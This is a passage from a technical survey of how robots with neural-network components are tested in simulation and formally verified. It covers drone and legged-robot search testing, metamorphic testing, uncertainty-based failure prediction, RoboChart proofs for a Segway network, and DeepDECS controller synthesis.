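Clearance is also an incomplete measure of success. A drone that hovers at its starting point can stay well clear of obstacles without finishing its mission, so the tests also need a time limit. Tests with different goals need different scores. For example, *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) looks for routes that make a vessel's software adapt itself.

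### Near misses of a drone and a walking robot

In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) tested a simulated drone's obstacle avoidance. Each scenario contained two box-shaped obstacles, each defined by five numbers for its size, position and rotation.

To run fewer simulations, the researchers trained a small neural network, called a surrogate, to predict the minimum clearance from the ten numbers. The search generated random scenarios in batches and kept those with the lowest predicted clearance. It then swapped some for others to make the set more varied, and ran only the final set in the full simulator. The surrogate is part of the testing tool, and the search treats the drone's own software as a black box, so the same approach would work on a drone with a perception network.

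Across three missions, 375 of the 900 simulated flights (42%) were "critical", meaning that the drone came within 1.5 m of an obstacle. Another 73 flights ran out of time. The baseline was the random generator that had produced the surrogate's training data. This generator already avoided many uninteresting layouts, and 265 of its 2,716 simulated flights (10%) were critical.

The fourfold gain does not count the 2,716 flights simulated to train the surrogate. With them included, the method used 3,616 simulations, while the random generator would need about 3,840 to find 375 critical flights at its usual rate. The method therefore saves few simulations over three missions, and it saves more only if engineers reuse the surrogate on further missions. The comparison is also uneven because the baseline flights all came from a single, simpler mission.

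The surrogate also loses accuracy when it is reused on other missions. Shrinah and colleagues trained it on one straight flight and rotated or shifted every other mission to match. Its typical error was 0.50 m on the original mission and 0.71 m on a mission that crossed the obstacle area once. On missions that crossed the area two and three times, the error was 1.35 m and 1.46 m, about as large as the 1.5 m limit. The surrogate is useful for choosing what to simulate but cannot replace the simulation.

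Many of the obstacle layouts behind the 375 critical flights probably exposed the same weakness. In a comparison based on the rules of a 2026 testing competition, the method produced the most varied obstacle layouts of four tools, but it ranked third for variety of flight paths on one mission and last on the other two.

In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025) used an evolutionary search to test ANYmal, a four-legged robot that inspects industrial sites. They began with five hand-made scenarios, such as narrow corridors and cluttered spaces, and let the search move and resize the obstacles. For doorways, the search could move the robot's starting position instead, so the robot saw the same door from different angles. A run failed if the robot ran out of time or a safety function stopped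 it close to an obstacle.

One experimental navigation algorithm succeeded in 40.3% of the generated tests, and a newer one in 71.2% of the same tests. The newer algorithm may well be better, but the search selected these tests to make the older one fail. A search aimed at the newer algorithm might find weaknesses that the older one does not have.

The robot's maker, ANYbotics, then used the tool for six months on five of its own algorithms. The results are confidential, but in a survey of eight engineers, the company's staff reported that the tool found deficiencies that manual tests had missed.

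### Why found failures do not give a failure rate

A failure rate depends on how often each situation occurs in operation, and a search leaves this frequency out by design. The search results therefore do not show that the drone comes too close to an obstacle on 42% of its flights, or that the walking robot fails on 60% of its patrols.

Suppose strong gusts occur on 1% of a drone's flights, and the drone fails on half of those flights and on 0.1% of the others. Its failure rate in operation is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.6%. If a search soon finds the gusts and spends 90% of its simulations on them, about 45% of the simulations will end in failure. Running more simulations would change that percentage again, although the drone would be the same.

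In principle, engineers could correct for this by weighting each result according to how often the scenario occurs in operation and how likely the search was to choose it. They rarely know how often scenarios occur, and the search's probabilities are hard to calculate because each choice depends on all the earlier results. In driving, users generally choose the scenario parameters themselves instead of taking them directly from crash records, according to *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026).

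The operational failure rate has to come from a separate random sample, as it does for a network tested alone. Even the random generator's 10% is not an operational rate, because Shrinah and colleagues designed the generator to cover different types of obstacle layout evenly. A search that finds no failures doesn't show that the rate is low, because the search may have got stuck or its parameters may leave out the real danger, such as a glass door.

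### Models that supply the scenarios and the oracle

Testing a robot in simulation requires scenarios, simulator settings and checks that determine whether a run passed. If engineers write these separately, they can easily become inconsistent. *Model-Driven Simulation-Based Analysis for Multi-Robot Systems* (Harbin, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2021) presents ATLAS, a tool that generates much of this material from one explicit model.

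The model lists the robots with their sensors and batteries, the regions they work in, and the mission's goals with any time limits. ATLAS uses it to generate configuration files for the simulator and a layer of software that passes messages between the robots and the program that coordinates them. This layer also checks the goals during each run and logs the results, so it serves as the test oracle. Engineers still have to write the coordinating program and the rules for measuring each goal.

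One of their missions used a team of underwater vehicles to find objects on a stretch of seabed. Two other vehicles had to confirm each dangerous object, and one other had to confirm each harmless one. The team could have three or four vehicles, each with a narrow sonar (10 m) or a wide one (20 m). There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to equip four vehicles and 4 × 2³ = 32 ways to choose and equip three. The total of 48 designs is small enough to simulate them all without a search of the design space.

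With a simple coordinating program, 8 of the 48 designs missed no detections, and the worst design missed 7. With a program that adapted each vehicle's route to its sonar, more than 40 designs missed none, and the worst missed 2. The logs also showed that one component can cause several failures. When one particular vehicle had the narrow sonar, it tended to miss an object at the edge of its area. The team then lost three detections at once, because without the first detection no other vehicles went to make the two confirmations.

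Harbin and colleagues then ran one of the best designs 30 times without changing anything. With the adaptive program, the design missed a detection in some of those runs. A single simulation with no missed detections is therefore weak evidence of how a design will behave, even in the simulator.

ATLAS became part of SESAME, a European project on teams of robots. The University of York (2021), which was responsible for testing methods, reported an investment of €7 million in the project and listed hospital disinfection among its intended uses. SESAME describes missions as executable scenarios, models that guide the design, configuration and deployment of the robots. CORDIS's *Secure and Safe Multi-Robot Systems* lists planned test tools for simulation and learned components. It also lists fuzzing, which feeds software altered or random inputs, for the dependability models that run on the robots.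 The code for the SESAME simulation platform is public.

The project claims more for these tools than its published numbers support. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the time up to December 2023, claims that intelligent testing "quickly uncovers corner cases", but gives no failure counts or comparison with other methods. The underwater experiments are firmer evidence, but they varied only the vehicles' equipment and the coordinating program, and did not test what happens when a sensor breaks mid-mission.

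Earlier work on self-healing systems, which detect and recover from their own faults, does include faults. In *Executable Model Based Testing for Self-Healing Cyber-Physical Systems Under Uncertainty*, Ma (2020) presents a test method developed with Shaukat Ali and Tao Yue. The engineer writes an executable model of the expected behaviour. Test software then runs the model alongside the real system, sends both the same inputs and compares their states. Suppose a drone should hover when it loses its position signal. If the model changes to "hovering" but the drone's software continues to the next waypoint, the test has found a fault.

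The test software also adds uncertainty, such as errors in sensor readings and motors that do not move exactly as commanded. A system might recover from a broken sensor under ideal conditions but fail to recover when another sensor is slightly wrong. Reinforcement learning, which improves its choices by trial and error, selects the inputs and uncertainties. This method found significantly more faults than random testing or testing aimed at coverage. In a comparison on six systems, the best combination of learning algorithms found, on average, two times more faults than the others.

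A model used this way as an oracle is only as reliable as the engineer's understanding of the system. The model and the system may disagree because the model is wrong. And if the engineer misunderstood how the drone should recover and made the same mistake in both, the test will pass despite the error.

### Metamorphic relations

Often nobody can specify the correct behaviour, even in a model. For example, there may be no way to calculate exactly how close a drone should pass to a pole in a gusting wind. Metamorphic testing still works here because engineers can compare two whole runs, as they would compare a photograph with its altered copy. If they mirror the scenario, including the wind, the drone's path should be mirrored too. Similarly, replacing a narrow sonar with a wide one should not make a team of underwater vehicles miss more objects.

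*Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) combined this idea with search. Yousaf and colleagues used single images to test only the perception stage of a robot that collects underwater litter. The networks, BLIP and CLIP, connect images with text and can identify what is in a scene. The tests used six small image changes that should not affect the answer, including rotation by up to 5°, zooming by up to 30% and sideways shifts of up to 3%.

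The search tries to make the change as small as possible and the difference in the answer as large as possible. The size of a change is

$$f = \sum_j \frac{|\theta_j - \theta_j^{n}|}{\theta_j^{\max}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the setting of change j, $\theta_j^{n}$ is the setting that leaves the image as it was, and $\theta_j^{\max}$ is the largest deviation allowed. Rotating an image by 3° and shifting it by 2% gives 3/5 + 2/3 = 1.27. For BLIP, the difference in the answer comes from the number of objects it reports in each of four classes. A class whose count changes by x contributes x/(x + 1), so if one piece of litter disappears and an extra fish appears, the difference is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

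Yousaf and colleagues conclude that the search was significantly more effective than random changes at exposing failures. But for BLIP, random changes did significantly better on some of the 30 test images.

A network can violate a relation without being wrong. If the software crops an enlarged image to its original size, a zoom of 30% removes about 41% of the scene. A bottle near the edge may disappear, and the network would then be right to change its answer. For CLIP, a violation means the confidence for some class changed by at least 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, depending on the threshold. A change that small might not affect what the robot does.

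Relations between whole runs need even more care. Shrinah and colleagues point out that two flights with the same geometry can differ because the drone arrives at a different speed or has just completed a different part of its route. The simulator may also give different results for identical runs, as it did for the underwater team. Engineers should therefore repeat both versions of a scenario and count a violation only if the two versions differ by more than repeats of the same version do.

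### Whether uncertainty predicted failures in driving

Simulated failures can also show whether a network's uncertainty would have given enough warning. The clearest early results come from driving. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) studied a network trained in sunshine to steer a simulated car from camera images. The tests included 265 failures, in which the car left the road. Some happened in rain, snow, fog or darkness, and others in sunshine with networks that the researchers had deliberately trained badly.

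The measure of uncertainty was the variance of the steering angle across the networks in an ensemble or across repeated passes with Monte Carlo dropout. Grewal and colleagues set the alarm threshold from laps in sunshine and looked for alarms in one-second windows before each failure. Recall is the share of failures that had an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct. These are the averages over the three groups of tests:

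| Method | Recall at 1, 2 and 3 seconds before failure | Precision at 1, 2 and 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100%, 99%, 84% | 100%, 100%, 89% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 100%, 97%, 84% | 81%, 81%, 71% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 passes | 98%, 95%, 83% | 39%, 38%, 34% |
| SelfOracle (checks images for unfamiliarity) | 94%, 79%, 64% | 67%, 60%, 53% |

The car drove at about 30 miles per hour, so it covered 40 m in three seconds. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work in the same simulator that found three seconds was enough time to avoid a failure. The ensembles were also fast because the network is small. Five copies took 2.5 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, compared with 13.6 milliseconds for the 32 dropout passes.

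The ensemble of 50 caught every failure in extreme weather three seconds ahead, but only 70% of those in moderate weather, a difference the averages hide. In a snowstorm at night, every image is unlike the training data, so the uncertainty may be high throughout the drive. An alarm would then come before every failure, but the weather would trigger it rather than the approaching failure.

The paper is inconsistent about how the researchers counted false alarms, so it is unclear whether the alarm can tell a dangerous moment in the snow from a harmless one. In the method section, they describe counting false alarms on sunny laps, but in the results section, they describe measuring precision in abnormal conditions. If the false alarms came only from sunny laps, the 100% precision does not show how often the alarm would stop a car that was driving well in the snow. The results in the table are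 also probably too optimistic, because they use the alarm threshold that worked best for each method on these same failures.

An ensemble may not do as well on another robot. In the surgical tests by Huang and colleagues, ensemble spread detected fewer than a third of the failures.

### From simulated failures to physical ones

A failure in a simulator is a prediction about the physical robot, and it can be wrong because the simulated wind, friction or delays are inaccurate. If the robot uses a perception network, the simulated images can also cause errors. The network may fail on an image that looks slightly wrong, or succeed because the image lacks the dirt and glare of a real one.

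Engineers measure the agreement by running the same scenarios in both settings and counting how often the outcomes match. They can also compare the clearances or the paths. Shrinah and colleagues compared simulated flights using dynamic time warping, which matches up the points of two paths before adding the distances between them. A robot that takes the same route slightly more slowly therefore still gets a good match.

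Suppose engineers choose 20 scenarios that fail in simulation and 20 that pass, and run all of them on a physical drone. Fourteen of the simulated failures also fail physically, as does one of the simulated passes, so the simulation matches the physical result in 33 of 40 cases. If these scenarios are typical of their groups and only 1% of ordinary flights fail in simulation, then 0.7% of all flights fail in both settings, while about 5% pass in simulation but fail physically. The simulator would therefore predict only about one in eight of the physical failures, and engineers could not discover this by repeating only the simulated failures.

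Simulation results vary between runs, which limits how closely physical tests can be expected to match them. When Shrinah and colleagues simulated 60 supposedly critical scenarios three more times each, 7 of them no longer had an average clearance below 1.5 m. If a physical drone failed to reproduce a similar share of the simulated near misses, random variation could explain much of the difference.

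The studies of search and uncertainty described here do not include these measurements. Shrinah and colleagues, Harbin and colleagues, and Grewal and colleagues worked only in simulation. Khatiri and colleagues adapted a tool that can reconstruct a real drone flight by adjusting the simulated obstacles, but they left doing the same for the walking robot to future work.

A close reconstruction would also be weaker evidence than it looks. If the simulated drone drifts too little in the wind, the software can compensate by moving an obstacle, and the simulated path will match the real one even though the drift is still wrong. A better test is to fix the obstacles at their measured positions, predict the path before the flight and then compare it with the path flown.

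## Formal models of robot software that contains a network

Simulation shows only what a robot's software does in the simulated runs. To show that the software can never ignore a stop command, whatever the order of events, engineers need a formal model, which is a description that a tool can analyse completely. They can model the conventional software directly, but a trained network in the same model needs different treatment.

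### What an engineer draws

RoboChart, from a group at the University of York, is a diagram language for robot control software. Its main element is the state machine, a diagram of states and transitions that shows what the software does in each state and what triggers each transition. Each diagram has an exact mathematical meaning, so tools can prove properties of it.

*Formal design, verification and implementation of robotic controller software via RoboChart* (Li, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) introduces RoboChart with a small ground robot that avoids obstacles. The engineer first lists what the hardware offers, which here is an operation that sets the robot's forward and turning speeds and an event that reports an obstacle on the left or right. The state machine has two states, Moving and Turning. The robot drives forward in Moving until an obstacle event occurs. The software then resets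 a clock and enters Turning, and after π/2 time units it returns to Moving.

The accompanying editor, RoboTool, generates C++ code and a mathematical model from this drawing. In each cycle, the code reads the sensors, runs the state machine until no transition is possible, and sets the motors. Engineers still have to write the code that communicates with the actual sensors and motors.

Li and colleagues used the generated code for a larger exploration task, in simulation and on two kinds of physical robot. They used a model checker to confirm that recorded simulation runs agreed with the mathematical model, but they did not prove the code generator correct. At the time, the generator could simulate only one controller with one state machine.

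RoboSim is a companion notation to RoboChart for describing simulations. A RoboChart design can respond to events in any order, but a simulation usually runs in cycles, and in each cycle it reads all its inputs before producing any outputs. RoboSim describes the software in that cyclic form.

### What the tools receive

The mathematical model uses CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a notation for processes that interact through events. Without its clock, the obstacle-avoiding robot looks roughly like this:

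$$\text{Moving} = \text{move}!\text{forward} \rightarrow \text{obstacle}?s \rightarrow \text{Turning}(s)$$

$$\text{Turning}(s) = \text{move}!\text{turn}(s) \rightarrow \text{Moving}$$

An exclamation mark means sending a value, a question mark means receiving one, and an arrow means "and then". The robot drives forward, receives the side s that the obstacle is on, turns accordingly and starts again.

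The model checker FDR explores every sequence of events such a model allows. For example, an engineer might require that a turn command immediately follow every obstacle event. FDR either confirms this or returns a sequence that breaks the rule. The requirement can also be written as a process, and FDR then checks that the design refines it, meaning that the design does nothing the requirement forbids.

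FDR cannot handle real numbers, so engineers must replace a network's weights and outputs with a small set of rounded values. A theorem prover avoids this rounding by reasoning with formulas instead of listing cases. Isabelle, the prover used with RoboChart, checks every step of a proof, but a person often has to guide it.

For each process, Isabelle works with a contract that has three parts. The first states when the process is safe from running forever without responding, the second what it can do while it waits, and the third what has happened when it finishes. Consider a controller that receives an error e and the error's rate of change d, and outputs Pe + Dd, where P and D are constants. The first part of its contract is always true, and the other two cover these situations:

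| Events so far in the cycle | What the controller does next |
|---|---|
| None | Accepts e |
| e | Accepts d |
| e, d | Sends Pe + Dd |
| e, d, Pe + Dd | Ends the cycle |

### A network as a component

*Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks* (Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock, 2023) added trained networks to RoboChart. The networks must be fully connected, so each neuron receives the output of every neuron in the previous layer. They must also use the ReLU activation function, max(0, x).

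The engineer draws a block for the network, connects it to the same events as an ordinary controller, and supplies the weights and biases (the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums). *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software* (Attala, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes software that generates the mathematical model and checks that the weights, layers and connections fit together.

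The model represents each neuron as a process. The process receives the previous layer's outputs, multiplies them by its weights, adds the products and the bias, applies ReLU and sends on the result. The neurons in a layer run in parallel. The model hides the messages between neurons, so the rest of the software exchanges only inputs and outputs with the network.

A trained network computes the same function whatever order its neurons finish in, so the proofs omit most of this detail and use a simpler version of the model with a fixed order. Attala (2023), in *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components*, used FDR to check that the two versions agree for various network sizes. The main benefit of the process model is that it gives the network the same interface as the controller it replaces, so engineers can compare the two directly.

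### The Segway's network

The case study is a Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled robot. In each cycle, a state machine reads the sensors and sets the motors by combining the outputs of three controllers, for tilt, speed and rotation. If the robot tilts too far to recover, the software stops the motors. Attala and colleagues replaced the tilt controller with a network.

The controller's formula is Pe + Dd, although its name in the model suggests a PID controller, which would also respond to the accumulated sum of past errors. The missing sum matters because the method can only replace a controller that takes all its inputs and produces its outputs in each cycle with no memory of the previous one. To replace a full PID controller, engineers would have to keep the running sum outside the network and supply it as another input.

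The network has two inputs, one hidden neuron and one output neuron. Attala gives these weights for it:

$$h = \max(0,\ 1.22838\,e + 0.132874\,d + 0.125424)$$

$$y = \max(0,\ 0.744636\,h - 0.107753)$$

Both inputs range from 0 to 1. This task doesn't need a network, since the original controller takes two multiplications and an addition. Attala cites a better reason to use one, an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which a network needed about a thousandth of the storage of the lookup table it replaced.

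### From a bound on the inputs to a bound on the output

Suppose e lies between 0.5 and 0.6 and d between 0.2 and 0.3. The weights are all positive, so the smallest inputs give the smallest output and the largest inputs give the largest.

| | e | d | Hidden neuron h | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.766 | 0.463 |
| Largest | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.902 | 0.564 |

Two calculations bound the output for infinitely many inputs. If a weight is negative, each calculation uses the opposite end of that input's range.

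These bounds always contain the true outputs, but they can be too wide when several neurons depend on the same input. Take an invented network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

Each of the two neurons has an output between 0 and 1, so adding the bounds gives a range of 0 to 2. But the two outputs are never positive at the same time, so the true range is 0 to 1. An exact method finds this range by splitting the problem into two cases: y = x when x is positive, and y = −x when x is negative. Both formulas are linear, so they are easy to bound.

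Marabou, a verifier for neural networks, combines this kind of case-splitting with linear arithmetic. An engineer gives it a network, a range for each input and a condition that the output should never meet. Marabou either proves that no input in the range leads to such an output or returns an input that does, which the engineer can use to retrain the network. Attala and colleagues compared Marabou with 13 other tools and found it twice as fast at proving a collection of properties.

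### The proof, step by step

The proof starts with a property that Attala and colleagues proved for the original software, which uses the conventional controller. If P is not zero, the other control constants are zero, and the tilt is within the limit, the software sets each motor's speed to the tilt multiplied by P.

The next step is to compare the network with that controller. A network conforms to a controller within a tolerance ε if the controller could produce all of the network's behaviour after a change of at most ε in its output values. The inputs and the order of events have to match exactly. In Isabelle, Attala and colleagues proved in 2025 that, for controllers of this type, conformance follows from a condition on numbers alone. For the Segway, the condition is

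$$\big|N(e, d) - (Pe + Dd)\big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } e \text{ and } d$$

where N is the function that the network computes.

This condition is the part that goes to Marabou. The engineer divides the range of each input into intervals, so that the possible inputs form a grid of small boxes. The method requires a controller whose output never falls when an input rises. Its output in a box then lies between its values at the lowest and highest corners, $C_{\text{low}}$ and $C_{\text{high}}$. For each box, Marabou looks for an input that satisfies

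$$N(e, d) \ge C_{\text{low}} + \varepsilon \quad \text{or} \quad N(e, d) \le C_{\text{high}} - \varepsilon$$

If Marabou finds no violation in any box, the network stays within the tolerance everywhere. The actual queries add a margin of one millionth to ε because Marabou cannot express strict inequalities.

For example, with P = 0.9, D = 0.1 and ε = 0.085, the controller's output runs from 0.47 to 0.57 in the box from the table above. The network's output therefore has to stay between 0.485 and 0.555, but it runs from 0.463 to 0.564, which fails the test. The network and the controller never differ by more than 0.01 in this box, so the test fails only because the box is too wide.

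A narrower box, with e between 0.50 and 0.51 and d between 0.20 and 0.21, allows outputs from 0.395 to 0.555. The network's outputs run from 0.463 to 0.473, so it passes. Intervals of this width divide each input's range into 100 parts, so covering every combination takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 boxes, and a smaller tolerance would need more.

The 2023 paper has a weaker version of the test, which the 2025 chapter corrects. The weaker version compares the network's output with $C_{\text{low}} - \varepsilon$ and $C_{\text{high}} + \varepsilon$, so a network could pass with an error of ε plus the whole change in the controller's output across the box. In the wide box, that error would be 0.185 instead of 0.085.

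Attala and colleagues used 100 intervals to verify the Segway's network with a tolerance of 0.085. The values are scaled from 0 to 1, so the network's output can differ from the controller's by up to 8.5% of the full range. If the controller's real output ran from −100 to 100, the difference could be up to 17.

The last step uses another theorem to combine the results. If a controller refines a specification, and a network conforms to the controller within ε, the network also conforms to the specification within ε. The property of the original software therefore carries over to the version with the network, except that each motor speed may be off by up to ε. The constants P and D must also match, because training fixes the network's behaviour for particular values of them. For example, a property that assumes D is zero carries over only to a network that conforms to a controller with D set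 to zero.

### What remained manual

Before any of this, Attala and colleagues had to move the Segway model's tilt controller out of a larger controller and into a separate component. They used refinement to justify the changes.

By 2025, RoboTool could generate the network's process model in a notation that Isabelle accepts, but translating that model into the formulas used in the proofs was not yet fully automatic. Isabelle also did not recheck Marabou's work. Marabou can produce a certificate, a record of its reasoning, and Attala and colleagues suggest reconstructing these certificates inside Isabelle. Until someone does that, an error in Marabou or in the conditions passed to it could invalidate the combined proof.

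The proofs also use exact real numbers, while the robot's processor rounds every result. Attala ran versions of the network in Java, C++ and Python on 30,000 inputs, and their outputs differed by at most one millionth. Rounding error is therefore negligible for this network compared with a tolerance of 0.085, but it can build up in a much larger network, which performs many more operations.

### Larger networks

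Each ReLU neuron either passes its sum on or outputs zero, and an exact verifier may have to consider both cases. In the Segway's network, the hidden neuron's sum is never below 0.125, so that neuron always passes it on. The output neuron can output zero only when e is below about 0.016, which leaves two cases for the whole network. If 300 neurons could each do either, there would be up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

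Verifiers use bounds like those in the table to settle many neurons in advance, and they discard whole groups of combinations together instead of checking each one. Narrow input ranges help because they leave fewer neurons undecided. The work can still grow exponentially in the worst case, which is consistent with the size limits that Bensalem and colleagues reported.

The number of boxes in the grid grows even faster. With 100 intervals per input, the five-input collision network of Calinescu and colleagues would need 10 billion boxes, and a grid over every pixel of an ultrasound image would be infeasible. For a controller as simple as Pe + Dd, a verifier could in principle avoid the grid, because the difference between a ReLU network and a linear formula is piecewise linear and can be bounded directly. This would not work for a more complicated controller.

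Attala and colleagues argue that their approach does not depend on the size or shape of the network. The theorems only require some tool to establish the numerical condition, so a better verifier could replace Marabou. Convolutional networks would require only minor changes to the RoboChart extension, according to the 2023 paper.

This is a reasonable defence of the theorems, and control networks are often much smaller than vision networks. However, a case study with two neurons is no evidence that the complete method would finish in a useful time on a network with thousands.

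### The robot outside the software

The property proved for the Segway concerns the motor speeds that the software sets, so it does not show that the robot stays upright. The tolerance limits how far the two versions of the software may differ when they receive the same sensor readings. On a physical Segway, a slightly different motor command changes the tilt, which changes the next reading. Later corrections may cancel the error or make it worse, depending on the robot's weight, its motors and the ground. Attala and colleagues do not study how such errors spread and leave this to future work.

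RoboChart describes the hardware only as a list of events, operations and variables. The obstacle-avoiding robot leaves its Turning state after π/2 time units, which is a quarter turn at one radian per time unit. If the wheels slip, the robot turns less than that and the software drives it forward anyway, but a proof about the state machine would still be correct. Li and colleagues also assume in their exploration model that hardware operations finish and take negligible time. A jammed motor would violate both assumptions.

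Many other researchers use hybrid automata, which combine a program's states with equations for physical motion. Such a model can include the Segway's tilt, so engineers can try to prove that the tilt stays within a limit. But the software, the robot and its surroundings all go into one model, so a proof may no longer hold if the robot gets a new motor.

Attala and colleagues prefer to model the software separately from the physical robot, so that the same model works for different robots. A related notation describes the physical side. This separation makes the software proof easier to reuse, but engineers still need a physical model, supported by measurements, before they can claim that the robot is safe.

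### No formula for a blood vessel

The old Segway controller served as the specification for the new one, but a network that finds blood vessels in images has no such specification. Attala and colleagues leave perception to future work. Attala calls writing specifications for such networks an open problem and considers the reliability of existing ones debatable.

The 2023 paper does point to a growing body of work on the problem. For example, *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Boyue Caroline Hu and colleagues, 2022) bases requirements on human vision. A requirement might be that the network still finds a vein in a slightly darker image, as long as a person can still see it. This gives a verifier something precise to check, but it has the same weakness as local robustness, since a network that makes the same mistake on the original and the darker image would satisfy it.

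Engineers can still verify the software around a perception network. For a blood-drawing robot, they might try to prove that if the reported centre of a vein is within 0.5 mm of the true centre, the controller never commands the needle to a point more than 1 mm from the true centre. The network then appears in the model only as a source of reported positions, so its size does not matter. The proof assumes that the reported centre is accurate to 0.5 mm, which no real network will achieve on every image. Engineers therefore have to measure how often the network misses this limit, and they can include the measured error rates in a probabilistic model of the robot.

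## Building a controller around measured perception errors

Once a probabilistic model of the robot includes the network's error rates, a program can search it for controllers that meet the requirements despite those errors. Calinescu and colleagues' method, DeepDECS, measures the errors, adds them to the model and then searches for controllers. They applied it to the waypoint robot, entirely in simulation, and to a system that keeps drivers attentive.

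### Markov chains and probabilistic model checking

In a discrete-time Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one, so anything the robot has to remember must be part of the state. The probabilities of all moves out of a state add up to 1.

For the waypoint robot, the chain covers one leg of a journey, from one waypoint to the next. Another agent is nearby with probability 0.8. If one is, the robot is on a collision course with probability 0.25. If no agent is nearby, the robot travels on. After a wait, it looks again and the same probabilities apply.

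Engineers write the requirements in a temporal logic, a notation for properties of sequences of states. Calinescu and colleagues use one constraint and two goals:

$$P[\neg\,\text{collision}\ U\ \text{done}] \ge 0.9$$

$$\text{maximise } P[\neg\,\text{collision}\ U\ \text{done}], \qquad \text{minimise } R^{\text{time}}[F\ \text{done}]$$

The letter U stands for "until", so the first line requires a probability of at least 0.9 that the robot finishes without a collision. R is the expected time until the robot finishes (F stands for "finally"). To compute this time, the engineer assigns a time to some of the moves. Travelling takes 9.95 time units, waiting takes 5, and setting off on a collision course adds 2.57.

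Probabilistic model checking computes such probabilities and expected values from the Markov chain by solving a set of equations, one for each state. DeepDECS uses the model checker PRISM, which also handles several other kinds of probabilistic model.

For example, suppose that perception were perfect and the robot waited on every real collision course. On each look, it would wait with probability 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 and would then be back where it started. The expected number of waits W therefore satisfies

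$$W = 0.2\,(1 + W)$$

which gives W = 0.25. The expected time is 9.95 + 5 × 0.25 = 11.2 time units.

In a parametric Markov chain, some probabilities are symbols instead of numbers. Here the symbols are the controller's probabilities of waiting, one for each possible network output. Each choice of values gives an ordinary Markov chain that describes a different controller. A value of 0.3 means that the controller randomly chooses to wait 30% of the time when the network gives that output.

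A robot that waits more usually has fewer collisions but takes longer to finish its journey, so there is rarely a single best controller. A controller is Pareto-optimal if no other controller is better on one goal and at least as good on the other. On a graph of safety against time, these controllers form a curve called the Pareto front. Someone still has to choose a point on the curve by deciding how much delay a given reduction in collisions is worth.

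### Sorting the test cases with two checks

The first stage of DeepDECS measures the network's errors on test data. It also sorts the test cases by the results of one or more quick checks (Calinescu and colleagues used two) that the robot can repeat on every new input during operation.

The confidence check passes an output if the network's highest class probability is at least 0.8, after temperature scaling has calibrated the probabilities.

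The other check is for local robustness. An output passes if no change of the input within a distance of 0.05 would alter the predicted class. The inputs are scaled, so 0.05 on the horizontal distance to the other agent corresponds to half a unit, the robot's radius. The software adds a layer to the network that computes an upper limit on how fast the scores can change with the input. If the gap between the two scores can change by at most 10 per unit of change in the scaled input, a change of 0.05 can alter the gap by at most 0.5, so a lead of 0.7 is enough to pass.

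The paper calls outputs that pass a check "verified", which is a generous word, since neither check proves that an output is right.

With n checks there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of results, and the software counts a separate confusion matrix for each. These are the counts for the confidence check alone:

| Check result | True situation | Network output: collision course | Network output: clear |
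|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | Collision course | 2,302 | 180 |
| Verified | Clear | 1,266 | 25,095 |
| Unverified | Collision course | 2,786 | 353 |
| Unverified | Clear | 8,447 | 8,571 |

The check passes 59% of the 49,000 cases. The network is right in 95.0% of those and 56.3% of the rest, so the check separates good outputs from poor ones. It is less effective on the errors that matter most, passing 180 (about a third) of the 533 collision courses that the network missed.

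The paper gives two inconsistent sizes for this test set. The worked example has 49,000 cases, described in a footnote as actual values from the evaluation. In the evaluation section, the test set is the fifth of 20,000 simulated cases not used for training, which would be 4,000.

### Inserting the error rates into the model

In the second stage, the engineer starts with a Markov chain that assumes perfect perception. A software tool then adds the network's errors to it. For each true class k, network output k′ and check result v, the tool needs the probability

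$$p_{kk'v} = \frac{C_v[k,k']}{\text{number of test inputs whose true class is } k}$$

where $C_v[k,k']$ is the count in the matrix for check result v. The denominator includes every test input of that true class, whether or not its output passed the check. It is 5,621 for collision courses and 43,379 for clear paths. The probability that the network reports a real collision course as clear and passes the check is therefore 180/5,621, or 0.032.

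The example printed in the paper does not follow this formula. It divides by the 2,482 collision courses that passed the check and gets 0.07, which is the chance of a miss among outputs that passed, not the probability the model needs. The four printed probabilities for each true class add up to 2, but a Markov chain requires them to add up to 1, as the formula's do. The tool reads the raw counts, not the printed probabilities, so the error may not have affected the published results.

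The next table gives the probabilities from the formula. The last two columns combine them with the model's assumption that 25% of encounters are collision courses.

| Network output | Probability on a collision course | Probability on a clear path | Share of encounters | Chance that a collision course is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, verified | 0.032 | 0.579 | 44.2% | 1.8% |
| Clear, unverified | 0.063 | 0.198 | 16.4% | 9.6% |
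| Collision course, unverified | 0.496 | 0.195 | 27.0% | 45.9% |
| Collision course, verified | 0.410 | 0.029 | 12.4% | 82.4% |

An unverified "clear" is five times as likely to be wrong as a verified one, which is a good reason for a controller to treat them differently. The low share of collision courses among the test cases (11.5%) does not distort the table, because the formula handles each true class separately.

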